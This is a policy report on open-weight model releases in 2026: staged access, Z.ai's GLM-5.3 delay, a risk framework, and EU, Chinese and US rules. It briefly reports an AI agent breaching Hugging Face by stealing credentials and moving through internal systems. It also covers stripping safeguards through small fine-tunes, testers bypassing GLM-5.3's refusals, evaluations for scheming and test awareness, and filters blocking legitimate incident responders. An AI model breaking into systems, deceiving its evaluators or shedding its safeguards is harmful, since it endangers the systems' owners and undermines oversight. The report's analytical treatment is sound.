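The American start-up Thinking Machines explained its reasoning in more detail in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July. It covers the company's general policy and the testing of its recently released models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

The company first ran its own tests. Some covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and checked whether the models could apply their knowledge as well as recall it. Others covered plainly harmful requests, including requests to an agent with tools. A third set paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

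Four outside organisations then had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model to reveal dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

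Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests, a method similar to one OpenAI had used earlier on gpt-oss. The altered versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its post gives no scores for these tests, so readers cannot see how close the comparisons were.

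This conclusion is easier to support than a claim that Inkling is safe. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Thinking Machines needed to show only that people could already download models at least as dangerous as Inkling. When it published its post, those models included GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so earlier releases had made Inkling's release easier to justify.

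Thinking Machines accepts that it will need a different approach as its models near the frontier. Its policy is to widen access in stages:

- Selected defenders use the model through a monitored interface, so that they can find and fix weaknesses early.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's machines to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
- The public uses it through a monitored interface, which lets the company see how people try to misuse it.
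- The company publishes the weights, if the evidence supports doing so.

The company can stop at any stage and can revoke access at every stage before the last, although a malicious user can do more with fine-tuning access than with an ordinary interface. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the intermediate fine-tuning stage as well as a safety argument for it.

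Thinking Machines has not yet made the hardest decisions about its policy: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should pause the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish more detailed rules, including conditions for stopping.

### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai could not rely on the same comparison in August because GLM-5.3 was better at building exploits than the open-weight models already available. The company announced the model on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

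Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the improvement entirely to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai did not expect the model to also become so much better at exploiting them.

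During the delay, selected security partners worked with GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. eWeek reports that Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit functions for these partners. Other customers could apparently use the rest of the model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, written before the weights came out, lists Z.ai's API, coding subscription and development tool as the first ways to access the model. Tse and colleagues later described a simpler sequence, in which partners evaluated the model before the API became available.

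Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these protections, only the refusal training comes with the weights.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said the company had spent the two extra weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card lists capability scores, including for hacking, but no results from that evaluation.

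The licence was also new. It permits local use, fine-tuning and commercial products, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it hosts GLM-5.3 for others. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies. The threshold exempts smaller hosting providers, and the dental software company could use the model without review.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, had no such delay. People had been using it on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. Z.ai then identified Ox Alpha as its own model and released the weights under the MIT licence, apparently while the larger model's weights were still unavailable. Anonymous use can show a developer how much people like a model, but security testers had no particular reason to examine Ox Alpha.

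| Model | Wait between public use and weights | Safety testing before the weights | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None announced | No framework published | Outside tests, after release |
| Kimi K3 | 11 days | British and American institutes | Their joint results, 4 days before the weights |
| Inkling | Early access for testers | In-house tests, four outside organisations, fine-tuned versions | A summary in words |
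| GLM-5.3 | 14 days | Z.ai and selected security partners | Hacking scores and a list of flaws found |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Anonymous trial only | No delay for testing | Identity and weights together |

The GLM-5.3 delay did not become standard practice. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users in October and published the weights in November. Amazon offered Ergo as a download when it launched the model on 1 December. Mistral's Large 4 is also downloadable, but Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed.

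Z.ai's delay also differed from the process Thinking Machines recommends, because Z.ai announced a release date for the weights at the start and kept to it. Z.ai may have been prepared to miss that date if the tests went badly, but neither its model card nor Thinking Machines' post specifies a test result that would have prevented the weights' release. Özcan and colleagues propose making each level of openness depend on demonstrated safety, which would require developers to specify such results.

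### A framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published guidance for release decisions, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Three of its eight named contributors work at Z.ai. The framework covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. It leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

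The framework has four dimensions. The deployment environment (E) is where, how and under what oversight people run the model. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from criminals to human error. Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand and recover from that harm. A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb.

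There is no formula for combining the four factors, so developers have to judge them together. Whether the same model is acceptable to release can change from year to year, depending on how well defended its possible targets are.

Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower capability thresholds for open weights than for closed models. Closed providers use filters and account bans to stop some misuse before it causes harm, and open weights come without these protections. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals make 1,000 attempts at an attack with a model that would let 5% of them succeed without safeguards. About 50 attempts would succeed if the weights were open, compared with about 5 if the model were closed and the provider's filters blocked nine in ten attempts. An open-weight model would need a success rate of only 0.5% to keep the number at 5.

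Open release also lets more people try to remove a model's safeguards. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, so that ordinary users only have to download it. Developers should therefore judge a model by the most a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release.

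Openness can also raise R by giving defenders a model they can adapt. Tse and colleagues allow that developers might raise thresholds over time if outsiders prove good at finding threats. They do not estimate how much lower the thresholds should start.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards or fine-tunes it for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or opens it in stages. In the red zone, it suspends or postpones release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only measures outside the model can help, such as better defences and action by the sites that distribute it.

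### GLM-5.3 under the framework

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not place it in a zone. Placing it would mean assessing each dimension separately, and much of that assessment depends on evidence that Z.ai has not put in its model card.

Deployment of the model became very open on 28 August. Its Hugging Face page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned versions. Z.ai has little control over where these copies run, apart from the licence's review of very large hosts. It acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people changed or used the model.

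Hardware requirements somewhat limit who can misuse the largest models. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) puts the minimum at 217 GB. That must refer to a heavily compressed version, because the model's 753 billion parameters need about 1,500 GB at two bytes each. Few people have such a machine at home, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But people can rent machines or use a hosting provider, so the cost of hardware does not exclude ordinary users.

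For enabling capability, the framework requires worst-case testing with malicious fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines reported such a test for Inkling. Z.ai's model card reports none for GLM-5.3, although the test was more important for that model because it is more capable. The framework also recommends retesting whenever a developer changes the post-training, and Z.ai's extra evaluation fits this advice.

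GLM-5.3 also shows how demanding the worst-case standard is. All of its gains came from post-training, with which Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit-building tests. GLM-5.2's public weights already contained the starting point for that training, so another organisation with similar skill and computing power could have tried the same from June onwards. A strict worst-case assessment of GLM-5.2 would have had to cover that possibility, and few developers would have the resources to run such an assessment properly.

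Z.ai did more to improve societal resilience than any other dimension. On 14 August it opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were of high or critical severity. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source maintainers. Finding flaws helps only once maintainers write fixes and everyone who runs the software installs them, so the number found is a poor measure of how much safer the public was by 28 August.

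Z.ai's use of staged access and vetted partners during the two weeks fits the yellow zone. Its final step, the full release of weights, is harder to place because the framework's table of decisions lists that option only in the green zone, which requires acceptable risk even from maliciously altered versions. Z.ai's model card contains no evidence that the model meets this requirement. The later tests by CAISI and Japan's institute also make a green classification hard to defend without an argument that defenders were ready or that similar tools were already widespread.

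Tse and colleagues recommend third-party audits for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter requirements for those that match them. Under this proposal, how much scrutiny GLM-5.3 needed would depend on the benchmark used. By Z.ai's own scores, it was slightly ahead of the best closed models at finding known flaws and well behind them at exploiting flaws.

The framework came out nearly three months after the weights, so it did not bind Z.ai in August. Z.ai also helped write it, which gave the company a chance to present its own release as good practice. But its standards are stricter than what Z.ai has documented for GLM-5.3, and outsiders can now hold Z.ai's next release to them.

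### What two weeks can achieve

Wagner saw the delay as a sign that risk management for open weights in China was becoming more sophisticated. That is a reasonable view of the change since June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework. However, Wagner's employer later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was not an outsider.

A stronger argument for delay is that it gives defenders time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April, more than four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's two-week delay made up roughly a tenth of that period. But most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview, and the two weeks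 may have been the first chance for Z.ai's partners to use a comparable model.

Two weeks is long enough to run tests, warn the maintainers of important software and prepare some fixes, but too short for most organisations to install them. The dental software company might update its servers in that time if someone is watching for the fixes. Its customers' computers would probably take longer.

The delay could do less to make the model itself safer, because more refusal training would have given limited protection once the weights were public. Testers at Anthropic later bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques.

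*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the announcement on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If he is right, a short delay would only postpone the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both compete with Z.ai, require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that restriction has no end date.

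The same article suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 had never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. That was a fair point in August, but it does not apply to GLM-5.3, which did much better when Japan's institute tested it.

Others object to holding models back without stronger evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when a risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures cannot reduce it. On this view, those who want restrictions have to show how likely and serious the harm is, and how confident they are in both estimates. A voluntary two-week delay imposes little burden by that standard, but an indefinite one would need much better evidence and would deprive defenders of the model in the meantime.

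### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-documented example of that defensive use came a month after GLM-5.2's release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how an AI agent broke into the company's systems. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

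Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The team first sent the attack logs to closed models, reportedly Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

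The attacker turned out to be a group of closed models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The incident is therefore not evidence of what criminals do with open weights, but it shows that keeping weights private does not prevent every serious accident.

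Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, draws on the case to argue that attackers already ignore guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities (interview in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company was more restrained in its own disclosure, where it wrote that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident.

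Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the value of open models for defence. He argued, in remarks reported by The Next Web, that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case does not refute this, because Hugging Face had specialist engineers, suitable hardware and a working alert system, and most hospitals and dental practices lack at least some of these. GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation, but people still had to fix the weaknesses, rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials.

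Providers of closed models could meet part of the need by approving incident responders in advance, so that their filters do not block legitimate work. The responders would still have to send sensitive logs to another company. Hugging Face avoided this by using GLM-5.2.

If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.2 for two weeks, the weights would have come out on 30 June, still about two weeks before Hugging Face needed them. If the delay had been a month or more, Hugging Face's team would have had to look for an older model during the attack.

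## Laws and official policies on open-weight models

Z.ai's two-week delay was voluntary, and so is the framework it later wrote with Concordia AI. Governments have begun to add binding rules, but most apply to organisations that train the largest models or run services for the public. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model, as the dental software company does, has few legal duties concerning the model itself, though it must still obey ordinary laws on patient data and faulty products.

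### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops or commissions a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon, when they offer models in the EU.

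Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the last three duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary because an open release may reveal little about the training data, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement of this part of the Act on them.

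To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence that restricts companies above a certain number of users does not qualify, so Llama 2's licence would not have qualified. Developers may sell optional services alongside a free model, so Amazon's paid hosting of Ergo would not by itself rule out the exemption.

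GLM-5.3's licence is a harder case because it requires a security review of very large companies that want to host the model. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk, as long as they do not unfairly target particular users. Z.ai's condition depends on a host's revenue, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the host's use of the model would be.

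The exemption removes the duty to prepare documentation for downstream developers, although they take on more of the safety work when they use open weights. The Commission reasons that an open release is already transparent. It expects the public information to cover at least the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into a product. This information would help the dental software company install Ergo, but the Commission's list does not specifically include how well Ergo's refusals survive fine-tuning.

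### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power matters because better training methods can produce a very capable model with less computation.

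The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission disagrees, the provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and other security threats, although protection against theft has little purpose after the developer publishes the weights.

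On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but GLM-5.3, the Kimi K3 models and Ergo are too recent for that extension.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release. It therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This approach is realistic, but it requires developers to anticipate modifications that other people will invent later.

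### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's test, a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A modifier would become a provider at a third of that, or 10^25 operations. A fine-tune that took 10^21 operations would use one ten-thousandth of that threshold.

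Some upstream developers do not disclose their training computation. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate it, the modifier uses a standard figure set by the Commission instead. The figure is a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission uses 10^23 for the second group because it is the indicative threshold for counting a model as general-purpose.

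| What the modifier knows about the original model | Line for becoming a provider | A fine-tune of 10^21 as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 | 1/10,000 |
| Systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 1/3,300 |
| No systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 1/33 |

In this example, the threshold for a modifier that doesn't know the original figure is one third of the threshold for one that does. The difference has no practical effect on small companies, which are far below both.

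A common approximation for training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Suppose the dental software company's model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and its eight years of support conversations come to 100 million tokens. Training on them three times would take 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^8, or about 1.8 × 10^20 operations. To reach 10^25 operations, the company would need about 17 trillion tokens, roughly 170,000 times as much text as it has.

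The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will not make a developer a provider, so that developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. A modifier that does become a provider only has to document its own changes and new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission.

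The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to a model's danger. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that people can remove a model's safety training with a tiny amount of further training, and cites an experiment that needed only ten examples. Training the same hypothetical model on ten examples of 500 tokens each, with five passes through the data, would take about 1.5 × 10^16 operations, which is less than two billionths of the 10^25 threshold.

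Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act, because the computation threshold is only indicative and the basic test includes a significant change in systemic risk. A company that deliberately stripped a dangerous model's safeguards and published the result might meet that test however little computation it used. But the Commission's FAQ states that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one-third of the original computation, and a small company could reasonably rely on that wording.

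The criterion can also miss large gains in capability. An outside organisation that achieved the gains separating GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 with less than a third of the original computation would stay below the threshold.

The Commission justifies the line partly on the grounds that an upstream developer cannot reasonably anticipate how a modification above it will change systemic risk. This implies that the developer should anticipate smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards, in its own assessment. That reasoning supports the worst-case tests that Thinking Machines ran on Inkling, but it does not require anyone to test the version that the dental practices will use.

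If the upstream developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution and use, the Commission treats a company that puts the model into a product sold there as the model's provider, even if the company hasn't modified it. A small downstream company in this position would have to publish a summary of training data that it may never have seen.

### Products built on open models

The AI Act's separate rules for finished AI systems can apply to the dental software company. If it sells its assistant in the EU, it must make sure patients know they are talking to an AI system. An assistant that ranked emergency patients by urgency would count as high-risk, with stricter duties on testing, records and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these stricter duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

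Product liability will matter sooner, because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If the assistant gave faulty advice about sedation and a patient was injured, the patient could claim compensation from the company without proving that it was careless, but would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can presume some of this in technically complex cases.

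The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model is therefore probably exempt. It is less clear whether a company is acting commercially when it gives away weights partly to attract customers to its paid services. If courts decide it is not, an injured patient would have a claim against the company that sold the assistant but not against the upstream developer.

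### China's safety frameworks

China's most specific official statements on open weights are in guidance documents. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report from the state news agency, states that research institutes and companies produced the third version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet and AI regulator.

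*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), says Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. Version 2.0 warned that defects in a base model could spread to products built on it and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer found its technical response unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

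The recommendation about open-source communities also dates from version 2.0. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants model developers and these communities to work together on rules for disclosing risks, prohibiting specific uses and clarifying security obligations. This gives repositories and the people who maintain derivatives a role in shaping the rules, but the recommendation is guidance and does not require repositories to remove anything.

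TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the technical problem more directly: users of open models can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and developers cannot update or repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards and customers cannot adjust them. The framework has separate guidance for model developers, companies that build and deploy applications, companies that operate them, and users. A company like the dental software firm would belong to the second and third groups.

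Chinese officials also acknowledge that some necessary testing does not exist yet. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre says regular professional testing of safety guardrails is urgently needed. Wang also wants such testing for contaminated training data and backdoors (hidden flaws that let an attacker in) in open-source components.

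China's guidance can become binding faster than similar guidance elsewhere. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the US government's voluntary AI risk framework, but expect China to turn its version into standards and regulation much sooner. TC260 had already done this for the labelling of AI-generated content.

China's existing binding rules apply mainly to those who offer a service. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who provides such services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. This includes hosting providers and application builders there, but the measures do not regulate the publication of weights as such. A national standard, GB/T 45654, published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), adds basic safety requirements for these services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is recommended rather than compulsory.

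### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. Other AI technologies would need an export licence.

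The draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but leaves out access through an API. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and a simpler licensing process for open-source exports. The exemption would protect copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation. It might not cover a new model on the day of release, because the weights would not yet be public. A developer such as Moonshot might need a licence under the simpler process if its next model contained listed technology.

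The final list could still differ from the proposal, but the proposal already has some effect. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade.

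These controls govern which technology can leave China, but they do not require anyone to check how a released model behaves after a foreign company adapts it. AsiaOne reports that preventing misuse is one of their aims, though a licensing office would have to do this before a model is released.

### The United States

Federal policy on open weights began with monitoring. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on marginal risk and prepare to act if the risk grew. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025,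 but CAISI's tests now provide some of the evidence the report called for.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

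SB 53 has no general exemption for open weights, and it treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available for others to modify or copy. A developer has to count its own later fine-tuning towards the computation threshold. But the law is aimed at organisations that have used that much computation themselves, so it doesn't cover the dental software company, even if the model the company adapts is above the threshold.

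Congress has not passed a comparable law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This requirement would matter more for open weights than for closed ones, because approval would be the regulator's last chance to prevent distribution. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

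Other politicians are more concerned about where the models come from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The report has no legal force. Its recommendations would not affect a dental company that uses Ergo, and if the company switched to another country's model, it would still have no one to monitor the model.

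| Official text | Status in December 2026 | Upstream developer | Hosting provider | Downstream developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Law, with fines possible since August 2026 | Copyright policy and data summary; testing and incident reports if the model has systemic risk | Little, if it hosts an unmodified model already on the EU market | Usually nothing below the one-third line |
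| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Depends on whether it supplies the model commercially | Possible liability as the supplier of a component | Liable for defects in a product it sells |
| China's Interim Measures | Binding since August 2023 | Duties if it runs a public service | Duties if it serves the public | Duties if it serves the public |
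| TC260 Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Advice on model development | Advice on operating applications | Advice on building and operating applications |
| China's export list | Draft, with some advance registration | May need a licence for restricted technology | Overseas deployment may need a licence | No duty to test its version |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Reports above 10^26 operations; a safety framework if revenue is high enough | None for hosting alone | None for ordinary fine-tuning |

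### Duties that no one is able to perform

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a legal duty that falls on a developer who no longer controls the model. Suppose someone uses a downloaded model with systemic risk to attack a hospital. The AI Act requires the upstream developer to track and report serious incidents, but the developer does not see the attack or the machine that ran the model. The hospital knows about the attack but may not know which model was involved. If the attacker used a hosting provider, that provider might have logs, but the rules for model providers do not require it to share them with the upstream developer.

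An upstream developer can still do part of this work by setting up a way for users and security researchers to report incidents, searching for public reports and publishing what it learns. These steps would more easily satisfy a duty to make reasonable efforts than a duty to know about every serious incident. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its normal reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, but a developer can't report incidents it never learns about.

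Responsibility for repairs is harder to divide. A regulator can tell an upstream developer to publish corrected weights, but only the dental software company can put them into its product. Below the one-third threshold, the EU's model rules do not require the company to do so, though product liability gives it a reason to act once it knows about the flaw.

No one has to assess most derivatives as models. The upstream developer tests the original and a few altered versions of its own. The downstream developer knows what it changed but does not count as a provider. It may have to do some testing as the seller of an AI system, depending on what the system does. An assistant that books appointments faces much lighter rules than one used in medical triage. Extending the full duties for systemic risk to every fine-tune would not solve this, because a thirty-person company could not carry them out.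 A simpler duty to retest a model's refusals and report the results would be more practical, if the company had a suitable test to run.

China's framework has a similar problem. TC260 assigns safety responsibilities throughout a product's life, and another official quoted by 央广网 describes a combination of self-assessment, outside verification and government checks. The shortage of routine guardrail tests that Wang described would hinder all three, because a company cannot show that it has met a standard when no one has developed a reliable way to measure it.

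### The debate over restricting release

One argument for restricting the release of dangerous models is that publication is permanent. If downstream developers cannot monitor or repair a model and upstream developers cannot recall it, a regulator that waits for proof of harm will act too late. Another argument is that a restriction before release makes the organisation best able to test the model responsible for its safety.

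Gomes, a special adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open models would move the risk elsewhere. Users who lost access might turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or developers outside Western regulation, where auditors could see even less. Gomes compares this with the smuggling of AI chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department dismantled a network that had exported at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. Weights would be far easier to smuggle, because they are files that people can copy.

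Smuggling proves that controls leak, but a control that raises the cost for most buyers can still reduce the total amount bought. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees used prohibited public AI tools. But employees using convenient chatbots against company rules is weak evidence of how many people would seek out a banned model of 750 billion parameters. The more serious obstacle to a ban is that several of the strongest open-weight models come from China. A ban in the US or Europe could stop local developers from publishing open weights and local hosts from serving the Chinese models, while the files remained available elsewhere.

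Restrictions would also harm some countries more than others. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. China and the US together had almost as many such regions as the rest of the world. Countries that cannot train a leading model depend on open weights to run one under their own control, so a restriction that is a minor inconvenience for an American company could leave them with no practical way to do this.

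Özcan and colleagues prefer tiered release to a simple choice between open and closed. The EU's exemption partly allows this, because a developer may verify users' identity and still count as open source, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Tiered release depends on a shared standard for moving to the next stage, which Özcan and colleagues find the industry lacks. A developer that skips the stages can also release an equally capable model while others are still testing theirs.

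Another approach is to hold those who profit from distributing a model liable for the harm it causes. Gomes favours liability as one layer of protection, because companies that sell modified models have assets and a reason to avoid claims. A hosting provider could require evidence of testing before serving a modified model, and an insurer could require it before covering a downstream developer, such as a dental software company. Courts already assess harm after the fact, so legislators would not have to predict every dangerous use.

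Liability does not reach anonymous users who publish a modified model for free, and it can fall on a company that could not have found the fault. If a hidden flaw in a base model causes an injury after fine-tuning, the model's developer, whoever fine-tuned it and the host may blame one another, and the smallest of them may go bankrupt before anyone establishes the cause. This risk would encourage some small companies to pay for a closed model instead. Liability would help the others only if they could buy competent testing.

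Export controls let governments act faster. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two closed models because the Commerce Department had required a licence for any foreign user, even inside the United States, and the company could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

A government could not achieve this with published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points. The clearest is before publication. Controls on chips and data centres can also limit who trains or runs the largest models, but they have less effect on small models that run on ordinary computers. Because no single country controls all the leading developers, if one country restricts exports, users elsewhere may download another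 country's models instead.

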